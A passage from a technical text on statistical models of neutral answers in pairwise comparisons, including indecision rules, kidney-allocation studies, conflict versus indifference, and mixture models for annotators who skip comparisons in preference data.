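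Separate tie parameters also correct Davidson's model in this example, but only because the neutral answers then no longer affect the estimate of d. That works when the people who skip are a random sample of the annotators. In the Rao-Kupper model, even a separate threshold gives an estimate of 0.27 for the long pair instead of 0.37, because the 44 still count as people who looked and perceived little difference. To use the information in real ties without counting skips as ties, a model must allow neutral answers to have more than one source.

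## Models that keep the evidence for each option separate

Marta, who saw nothing at stake, and Idris, who saw a large advantage on each side, gave the same neutral answer about the tenant's boiler. Subtracting the case for B from the case for A gives a result near zero for both of them, so a model that keeps only the strength difference d cannot distinguish the two.

Conflict depends on how much A offers that B lacks, and how much B offers that A lacks. A model can record these as two evidence scores and subtract one from the other only at the end. The sum of the scores then measures how much the choice matters, and the difference measures how clearly one option is better. Keeping the two latent strengths as well as their difference would not capture conflict, because two copies of the same excellent answer both have a high strength, but nobody is torn between them.

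Benavoli and Azzimonti also use separate models for limited discernment and conflicting goals. An earlier approach kept one score per option but let indecision depend on more than the difference between the scores.

### Five rules for indecision

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) turns several explanations of indecision into rules that an analyst can fit to data. Each rule gives a score to each of the answers A, B and neutral, and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. In the table, λ is a threshold that varies from person to person.

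| Rule | The person is indecisive when | Score for naming A | Score for neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The strengths differ by less than λ | d | λ |
| Large difference | The strengths differ by more than λ | d | Twice the size of d, minus λ |
| Both undesirable | Both strengths are below λ | s_A | λ |
| Both desirable | Both strengths are above λ | s_A | Twice the lower strength, minus λ |
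| Dominance | Neither option beats the other by at least λ on every feature | A's smallest advantage on any feature | λ |

The small-difference rule gives P(neutral) = exp(λ) / (exp(d) + exp(−d) + exp(λ)). This is Davidson's model on a different scale, with ν = exp(λ) and a strength difference of 2d. The large-difference rule seems odd, since a large difference should make the choice easy. McElfresh and colleagues included it only for completeness.

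The two desirability rules use information that d leaves out. Strengths of 2.0 and 1.9 are as far apart as −1.9 and −2.0, but with λ at 0, both options in the first pair are desirable and neither in the second is. The formula for "both desirable" is stricter than its description, because it produces indecision mainly when both options are good and fairly close. If the strengths are 5 and 1 and λ is 0, both options are above the threshold, but A scores 5 and the neutral answer only 2.

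Dominance is the only one of the five rules meant to represent conflict. Suppose one patient is 30 and drinks heavily, and another is 60 and hardly drinks. Each has an advantage, so neither dominates, and the rule predicts indecision no matter how much the person choosing cares about age.

### The kidney experiments

McElfresh and colleagues tested these ideas by asking people recruited online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the first study, everyone judged the same 15 pairs. One group of 62 could also choose to "flip a coin", while the other 60 had to pick a patient.

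| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Coin not allowed | 751 | 149 | not offered |

Under forced choice, the more popular patient got 83% of the votes. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, that patient got 89% if we drop the coin flips and 77% if we split them evenly between the two patients. Both figures differ significantly from 83%, but 15 answers from one person are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. Comparing the two groups implies that people who would have chosen the coin flip picked the more popular patient about 70% of the time when they had to choose.

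McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people can be indecisive between options that are not equivalent. That seems right if "equivalent" means exactly equal. But the totals do not rule out a simple threshold, where people see a slight difference but do not think it is enough to name a winner. Fitting the Rao-Kupper model to the totals of 581, 275 and 74 gives a predicted forced share of 81%, close to the 83% observed.

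One of the 15 pairs is harder to explain this way. When people could choose a coin flip, 35 of 62 did, while 22 chose the more popular patient and 5 chose the other. From these counts, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that 71% would choose the more popular patient if they had to pick one, but in the group without the coin option, 54 of 60 people (90%) did. This pair had the most coin flips and was picked out after the fact, so some of the gap may be chance.

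McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar pattern across their studies. If two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four, people who must choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most prefer to flip a coin if they can. They agree about which patient the difference favours, but apparently do not think one extra drink a week should decide who lives.

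Forced votes can therefore make a trivial difference look important. A 90% share corresponds to a d of 2.2 under Bradley-Terry. On another of the 15 pairs, only 9 of 62 people wanted the coin, but the forced votes split 42 to 18, which gives a d of 0.85. An analyst with only the forced votes would estimate a much larger strength difference for the pair that most people did not want to decide. Similarly, if annotators all notice the same misplaced comma, a reward model trained on their forced votes could learn a large difference between two responses that are otherwise about equally good.

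The wording of the option also limits what these results show about other neutral answers. Someone may choose the coin because they think a lottery is the fairest way to allocate a kidney. That person has a firm view of what should happen, unlike someone who presses "cannot say".

### Which rules fitted best

In the second study, each person judged 40 randomly generated pairs. After removing people who failed attention checks, McElfresh and colleagues had 132 in each group. They also removed 26 people who could use the coin but never did, leaving 106 in that group. For each person, they fitted every rule to 20 answers and tested it on the other 20.

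The table shows how many people each model fitted best on the test answers, and the typical probability each model gave to the answer a person chose. This probability is the exponential of the median log-likelihood (for example, exp(−0.85) is 43%).

| Model | Best fit, coin allowed | Typical probability | Best fit, coin not allowed | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 43% | 26 | 63% |
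| Large difference | 11 | 41% | 31 | 63% |
| Both undesirable | 8 | 41% | 1 | 57% |
| Both desirable | 22 | 44% | 1 | 58% |
| Dominance | 0 | 39% | 2 | 56% |
| Standard logit | 5 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
| Random answers | 1 | 33% | 6 | 50% |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% | 61 | 61% |

No single rule fitted everybody best. McElfresh and colleagues take this as evidence that different people are indecisive for different reasons. That is plausible, but 20 test answers are too few to say which rule a particular person follows. The typical fits of "both desirable" and "small difference" differ by 0.02 in log-likelihood per answer, which over 20 answers makes one rule only about 1.5 times as likely as the other. The neural network mostly memorised the training answers. It fitted them almost perfectly but, for the typical person with a coin, did worse than random guessing on the test answers.

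Indecision may not explain the results without the coin. The two difference rules are based on opposite assumptions about when people are indecisive, yet they fit equally well, at 63%. Both score A at d and B at −d, a gap of 2d, while the desirability rules score them s_A and s_B, a gap of only d. McElfresh and colleagues limited the weight on each patient feature to between −1 and 1, so the difference rules could represent people whose choices were more predictable than the desirability rules could. This could also explain why "both desirable" fitted well with the coin but badly without it, a result McElfresh and colleagues could not account for.

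The dominance rule was not the best fit for any of the 106 people who used the coin. But this is weak evidence against conflict, because the rule is strict. In randomly generated pairs like these, one patient is better on all three features only about 13% of the time, and someone following the rule would flip the coin for the rest. A person can be torn over some trade-offs and still settle many others easily, but the rule doesn't account for the size of a trade-off.

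McElfresh and colleagues also modeled a whole group by combining two rules. When fitted to answers from 100 people who could choose the coin, the combination had a test log-likelihood of −0.88 per answer, compared with −0.87 for the small-difference rule alone. The extra flexibility did not help, perhaps because pooling the answers had already obscured people's individual rules.

### A two-stage account of forced answers

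To fit their rules to people who could not choose the coin, McElfresh and colleagues assumed that these people answer in two stages:

1. The person draws A, B or neutral, with the same probabilities as if all three were available. If the result is A or B, they give that answer.
2. If the result is neutral, then with probability q they keep drawing until they get A or B. Otherwise they choose a side at random.

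(The paper's printed formula swaps q and 1 − q.) A little algebra shows that A's forced share is q times its share with neutral answers dropped, plus 1 − q times its share with neutral answers split. The two common treatments of neutral answers are thus the extremes of this account. Dropping them predicts the forced result if q is 1, and splitting them into half votes predicts it if q is 0.

In the totals from the first kidney study, the two shares were 89% and 77%, and the forced share was 83%, which puts q at about one half. The account fits less well for the pair where 35 people chose the coin. The two shares for that pair were 81% and 64%, and the forced share was 90%, higher than both. With so few votes, chance could explain the excess over 81%. But people forced to choose may also use a reason they would have considered too weak to act on if they had the coin, and redrawing from the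 same probabilities cannot represent that.

In the second study, McElfresh and colleagues estimated each person's threshold and q from forced answers alone. Forced answers do not identify the neutral share without further assumptions, so these estimates depend heavily on the chosen formulas.

### Evidence for and against

Flanigan and Si start from what a person cares about. Each of these priorities has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. For each priority j, let x_j be A's advantage over B, which is negative if B is better. The two evidence scores are

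e_A = the sum of w_j × x_j over the priorities that favour A

e_B = the sum of w_j × (−x_j) over the priorities that favour B

Let r = e_A + e_B be what is at stake, and k = e_A − e_B the difference. Flanigan and Si call r the valence and k the decisiveness. In the Bradley-Terry model, only k would affect the answer. Here, two thresholds, τ_r and τ_k, determine which of four states the person is in:

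| State | Condition |
|---|---|
| Indifference | r is below τ_r |
| Conflict | r is at least τ_r, and the size of k is below τ_k × r |
| A is better | r is at least τ_r, and k is at least τ_k × r |
| B is better | r is at least τ_r, and −k is at least τ_k × r |

Suppose Answer A to the tenant has an advantage of 1.0 on coverage, Answer B has an advantage of 0.9 on clarity, and they are equally accurate. Idris gives coverage and clarity a weight of 0.5 each, so his scores are 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B. Marta cares almost entirely about accuracy. She gives it a weight of 0.95 and coverage 0.05, so her scores are 0.05 and 0.00. With both thresholds at 0.25, the states are:

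| Case | For A | For B | At stake (r) | Difference (k) | Difference needed | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | Indifference |
| Idris | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.24 | Conflict |
| Moderate stakes | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.11 | A is better |
| High stakes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.24 | Conflict |

Marta and Idris both have a difference of 0.05 between the same two answers, but they are in different states. The last two rows show that the difference needed for a decision grows with the stakes. At a threshold of 0.25, one option must have at least 5/3 times as much evidence as the other.

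Real answers are noisy, so Flanigan and Si add logistic error. When the stakes are high enough, the probability of naming A is σ(β(k − τ_k r)), where β controls how consistent the person is. This is the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold that widens as the stakes rise. With β at 10, Idris would name A 13% of the time, name B 5%, and otherwise report conflict.

The width of the neutral band therefore depends on the pair. This could fit the extra neutral answers for Milan and Barcelona in the Vienna survey. Unlike a free threshold for each pair, this width is calculated from the features and weights, so an analyst can check it against new pairs.

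The indifference state is broader than indifference as defined earlier, because it also includes differences too small to notice. A slight improvement to one option does not end this state if the stakes remain below the threshold. As with d, we cannot tell from the two scores whether both options are bad.

### Priorities that depend on other decisions

Sometimes a person cannot say which option is better without knowing what else happens. Suppose a charity has two food parcels, each of which can go to your cousin or to a stranger, and you care mostly that both people get one. You would want to know who is getting the second parcel before saying who should get the first.

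Flanigan and Si show that forced comparisons can miss such a priority completely. Suppose your priorities are fairness, with a weight of 0.9, and helping your family, with a weight of 0.1. Giving a parcel to your cousin is fairer if the stranger gets the other one, and giving it to the stranger is fairer if your cousin gets the other one. These two cases cancel out, so your answers about a single parcel show only a slight preference for your cousin. An analyst who assumes that the decisions are independent would conclude that you want your cousin to have both parcels. By your priorities, that outcome is worth 0.10, compared with 0.95 for giving one to each.

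More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because someone who cared only about family would give the same pattern of answers. An editor who wants a news assistant to quote both parties about equally over a week faces the same problem when comparing single articles.

A neutral answer might help, but the model makes no firm prediction about when people would give one. If you considered the best case for each recipient, you would find strong evidence on both sides and report conflict, whereas fairness would contribute nothing if you averaged over the cases. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words first and then using comparisons to estimate the weights, though they leave open how best to ask.

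### Signs of indecision in interviews

Flanigan and Si looked at whether people feel torn when making comparisons like these. They analysed interviews that Vijay Keswani and colleagues had conducted with 20 people, each of whom talked through three choices between kidney patients. One participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" about choosing between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20.

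Flanigan and Si coded the transcripts, both by hand and with a language model, for explicit statements of difficulty, self-correction, going back and forth, hedging, and discomfort with having to choose. Of the 20 participants, 18 showed at least one of these signs, and 8 showed them on at least two of their three choices. So between 26 and 34 of the 60 choices contained a sign of indecision.

These numbers probably overestimate serious conflict, because hedging includes phrases such as "I think maybe", which people often use when speaking aloud. The choices were also about life and death, so they are weak evidence of how often someone comparing two recipes would be torn.

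### What happens when indecisive people must choose

Flanigan and Si then used simulations to measure how much harm forced choices do. Each simulated person gave a weight to each of five features of the candidates they compared. A learning program estimated these weights from the person's answers, assuming the Bradley-Terry model. For each question, it evaluated 50 random pairs and chose the one whose answer would probably be most informative. Flanigan and Si repeated this for 40 sets of weights.

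They set both thresholds to 0.25 and tried three ways an indecisive person might pick a side. The program's weight errors, measured as the sum of the absolute differences from the true weights, were between 14% and 24% of the maximum. The table shows how much worse these errors made its decisions, as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst available candidates.

| How an indecisive person chooses | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
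|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Decisions were only slightly worse on average, because the estimated weights still ranked most candidates correctly. The errors matter more if a single bad decision has serious consequences, or if someone publishes the weights as a description of what people value.

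They also differ in direction. When people followed their most important priority, as most subjects did in Slovic's gift-package experiment, the program gave that priority too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. Forced choices therefore made people look more single-minded than they were. When people favoured candidates like themselves, the weights shifted towards their own characteristics in 35 runs.

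### What happens when people can report indecision

In another set of simulations, Flanigan and Si let people report conflict and indifference, and the program learned from these reports. They compared this with two alternatives. In the first, an idealised forced choice, everyone followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, even on pairs that would otherwise have left them undecided. In the second, people could give a neutral answer, but the program dropped it.

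With both thresholds at 0.4, the weight errors after 100 questions, out of a maximum of 2, were 0.014 with reported indecision, 0.16 with idealised forced choice and 0.34 with neutral answers dropped. With reported indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is a realistic number to ask one person. With both thresholds at 0.6, the final errors were 0.012 with reported indecision and 0.62 with neutral answers dropped.

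Dropping neutral answers did badly partly because each dropped answer still used up a question. The remaining votes were also more lopsided than the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, as in the image-quality example, so the program was fitting the wrong model to them. It might never find the right weights, even with more of these votes.

More surprisingly, reported indecision beat ideal forced choices. A neutral answer can narrow down the weights considerably. Suppose two candidates differ by 0.8 in age and by 0.1 on each of the other four features, and the person reports indifference with a threshold of 0.25. If w is the weight on age, the amount at stake is 0.8w + 0.1(1 − w), which is below 0.25 only if w is below about 0.21. This one answer rules out every set of weights in which age matters a lot, whereas a forced choice would have shown only which candidate the person leaned towards.

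The advantage remained when the program had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights, and it learned almost as quickly as when it knew the thresholds in advance. Idealised forced choice did better only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about nearly everything.

### Whether to separate conflict from indifference

Flanigan and Si also tested a program that received a single "undecided" answer for both states. It learned the weights almost exactly as fast as the program that received separate reports, which is useful to a designer who wants to keep the interface simple.

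The program could probably distinguish indifference from conflict without extra information, because it had the candidates' features. The amount at stake is a weighted average of the five absolute differences. If the threshold is 0.4, an undecided answer must mean indifference when all five absolute differences are below 0.4 and conflict when all five are above it. The answer is ambiguous only when some are below the threshold and others are above it.

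A reward model that compares chatbot responses has to learn from the text which features matter, because it is not given a list of them. An annotator's undecided answer about two long responses could mean that they differ in nothing important or that they differ in everything. Separate reports should help more in this setting than when the features are listed, although the simulations did not test this.

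The distinction also matters when deciding what to do about a particular pair. If annotators are indifferent, a developer can ship whichever answer is cheaper. If they are torn, the developer may need to write a rule about priorities or let each user choose. Flanigan and Si argue that, as long as each decision can be judged on its own, being torn between two outputs is equivalent to being torn between two systems that differ only in that output. Treating a forced answer as a firm preference would then give the chosen system an endorsement that nobody intended.

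One "undecided" button therefore seems sufficient for estimating a few weights on known features, but the follow-up question described earlier is worth adding for open-ended text.

### What the simulations assume

The error of 0.014 is close to a best case, because real annotators are unlikely to be as reliable as the simulated ones. Flanigan and Si assumed that people report their states accurately apart from some noise, which affects only the choice between A, B and conflict. A simulated person reports indifference whenever the stakes are below the threshold and never otherwise.

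The program also had every relevant feature and selected its own questions. Flanigan and Si observed that it selected questions to get a balance of decisive and undecided answers, and they caution that the benefit may be smaller with randomly chosen pairs. Most annotation projects fix their pairs in advance, and many compare outputs that can't be described by a short list of features.

They also warn that people may overuse the neutral answer to avoid the effort of deciding. Suppose Karim, who pressed "tie" after nine seconds late in his session, reports indifference without reading the pair of candidates who differ by 0.8 in age. The program will put his weight on age below 0.21, even if age is all he cares about. The model gives accidental reports of indifference a probability of zero, so no number of honest answers afterwards can remove that limit.

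## Mixture and tree models of the neutral answer

A mixture model can account for annotators like Karim, who sometimes press "tie" without comparing the options. It assumes that each answer comes from one of several unobserved processes and estimates how often each process produces the answer.

### One answer with two sources

In the simplest version, the annotator skips the comparison with probability λ and answers neutral. (This λ is a probability, unlike the threshold of the same name in the kidney models.) Otherwise the annotator compares the options and follows Davidson's model. If T(d) is Davidson's tie probability, then:

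- P(A wins) = (1 − λ) × Davidson's probability that A wins
- P(B wins) = (1 − λ) × Davidson's probability that B wins
- P(neutral) = λ + (1 − λ) × T(d)

Only the neutral answer has two sources. By Bayes' rule, the probability h that a given neutral answer came from skipping is

h = λ / (λ + (1 − λ) × T(d))

Suppose λ is 0.2 and Davidson's tie parameter ν is 0.857. Annotators who compare two equal options then tie 30% of the time, so the overall neutral share is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44, and h is 0.20/0.44, or 0.45. As d grows, real ties become rarer but skipping does not, so h rises:

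| d | Neutral, if the annotator compares | Neutral overall | Probability that a neutral answer came from skipping (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 44% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 28% | 42% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 15% | 32% | 0.62 |
| 6 | 4% | 23% | 0.86 |

This makes a neutral answer weaker evidence of equality. Under Davidson's model alone, a neutral answer is 1.9 times as likely at d = 0 as at d = 3, but in the mixture it is only 1.4 times as likely. During fitting, each neutral answer still pulls d towards zero, but the pull is Davidson's multiplied by 1 − h. This factor is 38% at d = 3 and 14% at d = 6.

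"Skipping" is one interpretation of the λ component, but the formula requires only that some annotators answer neutral with a probability that does not depend on d. Joan, who knew no tenancy law, would count towards λ, as would people confused by the instructions. Some torn annotators might too, since conflict can persist when d is large.

### Fitting the model

The log-likelihood is the sum, over all answers, of the logarithm of the probability of the answer the annotator gave. For a neutral answer this is the logarithm of a sum, which is awkward to maximise directly. The usual method, called expectation-maximisation, alternates between guessing where the neutral answers came from and refitting the model:

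1. Choose starting values for the strengths, ν and λ.
2. Calculate h for every neutral answer. Every vote for A or B gets an h of 0, because only an annotator who compared can cast one.
3. Set λ to the average of h over all answers.
4. Refit Davidson's model, counting each neutral answer as 1 − h of a tie.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the estimates no longer change.

No round lowers the likelihood, but the procedure can converge to a solution that is not the best, so the analyst should try several starting values.

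With Davidson's model there is also a shortcut that shows where the estimates come from. The formulas above imply that

P(neutral) = λ + ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins))

If λ and ν are the same for every pair, the neutral share is a straight line when plotted against the geometric mean of the two win shares. The line crosses the vertical axis at λ, and its slope is ν. Suppose 1,000 annotators judge each of two pairs:

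| Pair | Votes for A | Neutral | Votes for B | Geometric mean of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 280 | 440 | 280 | 280 |
| Lopsided | 645 | 323 | 32 | 144 |

From the even pair to the lopsided pair, the neutral count falls by 117 and the geometric mean of the two vote counts falls by 136, so ν is 117/136, or 0.86. On the even pair, ties account for 0.86 × 280, or 241, of the neutral answers. The remaining 200 or so are skips, out of 1,000 answers, so λ is 0.20. The votes on the lopsided pair give a d of 3. Davidson's model without the extra component, fitted to the same 2,000 answers with one shared tie parameter, gives a d of 2.69 because it treats skipped comparisons as ties.

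The fractional weights in step 4 avoid the errors that come from cleaning the data by deleting every neutral answer with an h above one half. Here that rule would delete all 323 neutral answers on the lopsided pair, although about 123 of them came from real comparisons, and keep all 440 on the even pair, including about 200 that did not.

### Letting the skipping rate vary

One λ for everybody is unrealistic when Beth never skips and Karim skips late in the session. The analyst can let the log-odds of skipping depend on the annotator and the item:

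ln(λ / (1 − λ)) = g₀ + g₁ × position in the session + g₂ × length of the texts + uᵢ

Here uᵢ is annotator i's tendency to skip. The model assumes that these tendencies follow a bell curve across annotators, which keeps the estimates for people with few answers from being extreme. Step 3 then becomes a logistic regression with h as the outcome. To model lack of knowledge, the analyst can add a term for each combination of annotator and topic. The tie parameter can also vary between annotators, in which case Beth would get a large ν and a λ near zero.

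The earlier pairs of short and long answers show the benefit. In that example, 44 of 100 annotators pressed "tie" on the long pair without reading it. If the analyst lets λ depend on length and assumes that nobody skips the short pair, the estimated λ for the long pair is 0.44, and both pairs get a d of 0.41. A Rao-Kupper mixture gives both pairs a d of 0.37, whereas a separate threshold gave the long pair a d of 0.27.

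The assumption about the short pair is necessary because, without it, the two pairs have five unknowns (two strength differences, two skipping rates and ν) and only four free numbers to estimate them from. A covariate such as length or position helps most when the analyst has good reason to think that it changes how often people skip but not how often they see a tie.

### Response trees

A response tree breaks an answer into a sequence of smaller decisions and gives each decision its own model. For a comparison, the annotator first decides whether to commit to a winner, and then which one to name. If c is the probability of committing, then:

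- P(neutral) = 1 − c
- P(A wins) = c × σ(d)
- P(B wins) = c × σ(−d)

In the running example, c is 0.70, and d is 0.405, which is also its value when the neutral answers are dropped. If c is unrelated to d, a neutral answer gives no information about which option is better or by how much. Davidson's model can be written as the same tree, with a c that rises as the difference between the options grows. The mixture multiplies Davidson's c by 1 − λ.

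*Modeling Multiple Response Processes in Judgment and Choice* (Böckenholt, 2012) applies models of several response processes to agree-disagree questions, refusals to answer and choices among several options. *A new model for Acquiescence* (Plieninger and Heck, 2018) describes Böckenholt's tree models as a way to account for two habits, choosing the middle of a scale and choosing its extremes. *Hierarchical Models for the Analysis of Likert Scales* (Tutz, 2020) also models the neutral category separately, to keep it from biasing the estimated effects of explanatory variables.

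*IRTrees* (De Boeck and Partchev, 2012) showed that standard regression software can fit such trees, and tested one on a questionnaire about verbal aggression. In the questionnaire, 316 people answered "no", "perhaps" or "yes" to each of 24 items. The first decision in the tree is between "no" and the other two answers, and the second is between "perhaps" and "yes". If "perhaps" is a weaker "yes", one personal trait should drive both decisions. A model with a separate trait for each decision fitted much better (an AIC of 12,378 against 12,778, where lower is better), and the two traits correlated at only 0.39.

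Thus, people who readily moved from "no" to "perhaps" often did not readily move from "perhaps" to "yes". This is a reason to doubt scores that place a middle answer halfway between its neighbours, although De Boeck and Partchev say it is unclear whether the result holds for other scales.

Their method requires every answer to have a single route through the tree, so it cannot fit the mixture above, where two routes end in "neutral". Models that allow several routes to the same answer are called multinomial processing trees, and fitting them requires other software or a procedure like the one in the five steps.

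### Mixtures fitted to questionnaires

Hernández, Drasgow and González-Romá (2004), in *Investigating the functioning of a middle category*, applied an early mixture model to middle answers. The model fitted most scales of a personality questionnaire better when it divided people into two groups. The larger group almost never chose the middle answer, and the smaller group chose it much more often. But frequency alone does not show whether people in the smaller group held neutral views or were avoiding the question.

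In *General mixture item response models with different item response structures*, Tijmstra, Bolsinova and Jeon (2018) sorted people by how they used the middle answer. In one group, "neither agree nor disagree" is a position between agreeing and disagreeing. People in the other group first decide whether to avoid the question by choosing the middle answer, and they choose among the remaining answers only if they don't avoid it.

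They fitted the model to 1,000 people's answers to 36 items about close relationships. It assigned 340 people to the group that used the middle option to avoid answering, 79% of them with a probability above 0.95. The mixture fitted the data far better than a model that applied either account to everyone. In the avoiding group, people who avoided intimacy were somewhat more likely to avoid the questions (a correlation of 0.27).

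Tijmstra and colleagues also fitted both accounts to each group separately, and each group's own account fitted better. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had grouped people by which account fitted them better.

The model also assumes that a person uses the middle answer the same way throughout. Karim, who compared in the first half of his session and skipped in the second, would fit neither group. To avoid this assumption, *Modeling Within- and Between-Person Differences in the Use of the Middle Category* (Tijmstra and Bolsinova, 2025) applies the mixture to answers instead of people, so anyone can give either kind of middle answer, with a probability that depends on the person and the item. Its formula for the probability that a middle answer is informative has the same form as 1 − h.

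They applied it to 2,000 people's answers to 20 statements about manipulating and distrusting others. The model estimated that 31% of the middle answers, or about 5% of all answers, were uninformative. It fitted better (DIC 103,579, where lower is better) than a model that treated every middle answer as informative (103,842), and much better than one that treated every middle answer as uninformative (110,619).

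The 31% depends on the model, because no respondent in this study explained a middle answer. In the British interviews by Sturgis and colleagues, most people who chose the middle said they had no opinion. Both results can be right, since people know more about their own attitudes than about nanotechnology, but the difference suggests that analysts shouldn't use a value of λ estimated on another task.

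In simulations by Tijmstra and Bolsinova, when 20% of answers were uninformative and the analysis ignored this, people's estimated traits shrank towards zero and the thresholds on either side of the middle answer moved apart. A shared threshold had the same effect on the pairs of short and long answers. In the simulations with 50 items, the mixture model reduced the average bias by about 45%, with hardly any loss of precision.

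A tree model, like a mixture, can combine the two influences. *Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes* describes a tree in which one decision, whether to choose the middle, depends on both the person's opinion and their general liking for middle answers. For an annotator, c would then depend on both d and habit. That may describe someone who compares every pair but needs a lot of persuading to name a winner. It fits Karim less well, because he seems not to have compared some pairs at all.

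### When votes for A and B have two sources

The mixture so far assumes that annotators who skip always answer neutral. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's indecision model for perception experiments covers the reverse case, in which undecided people have to guess. Someone who perceives a difference inside a band around zero is undecided, and with only two buttons the result is

P(says first) = P(difference above the band) + ξ × P(difference inside the band)

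where ξ is the probability that an undecided person guesses "first". Now the decisive answers have two sources. With a third button, undecided people no longer need to guess, and ξ drops out. The model comparison described earlier casts some doubt on guessing as the source of biased choices.

Annotators who skip may also click A or B at random. *Investigating Heterogeneity in Response Strategies* describes an older mixture, the HYBRID model, in which one group answers according to the trait being measured and another answers at random. A pairwise version would add a random-clicking component to the mixture. If 10% of all answers are random clicks on A or B, about 5% of the votes on a pair with an obvious winner will go to the wrong option. Without this component, the model would underestimate how well the other annotators can tell the options apart.

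### Telling the components apart

Answers on a single pair cannot distinguish skipping from real ties, no matter how many are collected. The model fits the 42, 30 and 28 perfectly with λ = 0 and ν = 0.875, and equally well with λ = 0.30 and ν = 0.

Using several pairs helps only if they cover a wide range of d. With 1,000 answers on each of two pairs, one at d = 0 and the other at d = 3, the standard error of λ in the main example is about 0.05. If the second pair is at d = 1 instead, the neutral share falls only from 44% to 42% between the two pairs, and the standard error is about 0.37, which makes the estimate useless. Chatbot comparisons, where most models are fairly close, may be nearer to the second case.

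Many answers per annotator also help. In simulations by Tijmstra and colleagues, the model put 81% to 90% of people in the right group with 20 questionnaire items, and 93% to 96% with 40. With 20 items and only 500 people, a quarter of whom used the middle to avoid answering, it identified 28% to 39% of that quarter. In about one in four of these simulations, it missed the group completely. An annotator who has judged 20 pairs therefore shouldn't lose pay because of an estimated skipping rate.

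Planted pairs with an obvious winner measure λ almost directly, because annotators who compare the texts rarely answer neutral. But the estimate describes only these control pairs, and annotators who skip long texts may still read a short, easy pair.

Response times can move the probabilities for individual answers much closer to 0 or 1. Suppose that 90% of skipped comparisons take under 15 seconds, but only 5% of genuine ones do. Before response time is considered, the odds that a neutral answer at d = 0 came from skipping are 0.20:0.24. If the answer took under 15 seconds, the odds go up by a factor of 18 and h rises from 0.45 to 0.94. If it took longer, h falls to 0.08. Heck's *Extending multinomial processing tree models to measure the relative speed* gives a general method for adding response times to multinomial processing trees and demonstrates it on a model of recognition memory.

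Quick answers can have other causes. *Different Styles, Different Times* (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020) found in three studies that middle answers were slower overall, but that people answered faster when the answer matched their usual style. An annotator who often presses "tie" may therefore press it quickly even after reading both responses, so the model should let typical response times differ between annotators.

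Annotators' stated reasons for a sample of neutral answers can also anchor the components. If an annotator says they didn't compare two responses closely, the analyst can set h near 1 for that answer and use the model to estimate the rest.

### How the wrong tie curve creates a false component

The mixture model identifies skippers from neutral answers that the tie curve cannot explain. If the curve is wrong, the model can identify skippers when there are none.

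Suppose that nobody skips and that annotators follow Davidson's model exactly, with ν at 0.857. An even pair gets 35% for A, 30% neutral and 35% for B. A pair with d = 3 gets 80.6%, 15.4% and 4.0%. The analyst, however, uses the Rao-Kupper model, in which ties become rare more quickly. A threshold that produces 30% neutral answers on the even pair predicts only about 9% on the lopsided pair. Adding a skipping component closes the gap:

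| | True process | Fitted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Tie curve | Davidson, ν = 0.857 | Rao-Kupper, t = 0.45 |
| Skipping rate | 0 | 0.10 |
| d for the lopsided pair | 3.00 | 2.61 |
| Neutral answers on the even pair | 30% | 30% |
| Neutral answers on the lopsided pair | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The fitted mixture reproduces every percentage on both pairs, but it attributes two thirds of the neutral answers on the lopsided pair to annotators who never read the pair, when everyone did. The opposite mistake is also possible. If 10% had skipped and the rest had followed the Rao-Kupper model, the data would look the same, and an analyst who used Davidson's model would conclude that nobody skipped.

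Differences between annotators can cause the same problem. Pooling annotators with different thresholds slows the fall in neutral answers, and a mixture with one threshold would count the excess neutral answers as skipping. The analyst should first let thresholds vary between annotators, then check whether λ stays above zero.

### Checking a fitted mixture

The first check is how well the model predicts held-out answers. Holding out random answers from the two pairs above would not distinguish the models, because both fit those pairs perfectly. A new pair of intermediate difficulty, with a d of 1.5, would hardly help either. Davidson's model predicts 24.9% neutral answers for that pair and the false mixture predicts 24.1%, and detecting this difference would take about 12,000 answers.

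An extreme pair distinguishes the two models much better. If A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 3, Davidson's model predicts 4% neutral answers for A against C, while the false mixture predicts 11%. With 200 held-out answers on that pair, the likelihood ratio would typically be about 300 to 1 in favour of Davidson's model. So it's best to hold out whole pairs, including some lopsided ones where the other pairs determine the items' strengths.

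Next, the analyst can simulate data from the fitted model, with the same annotators and pairs, and fit the model again. If the new estimate of λ is far from the value used in the simulation, the real data set is too small or its range of d is too narrow. Tijmstra and colleagues ran simulations like this. In 600 data sets simulated without people who avoided answering, the model wrongly classified people as avoiding in only one, and there only two out of 2,000. Tijmstra and Bolsinova likewise found no sign of overfitting when every middle answer was informative.

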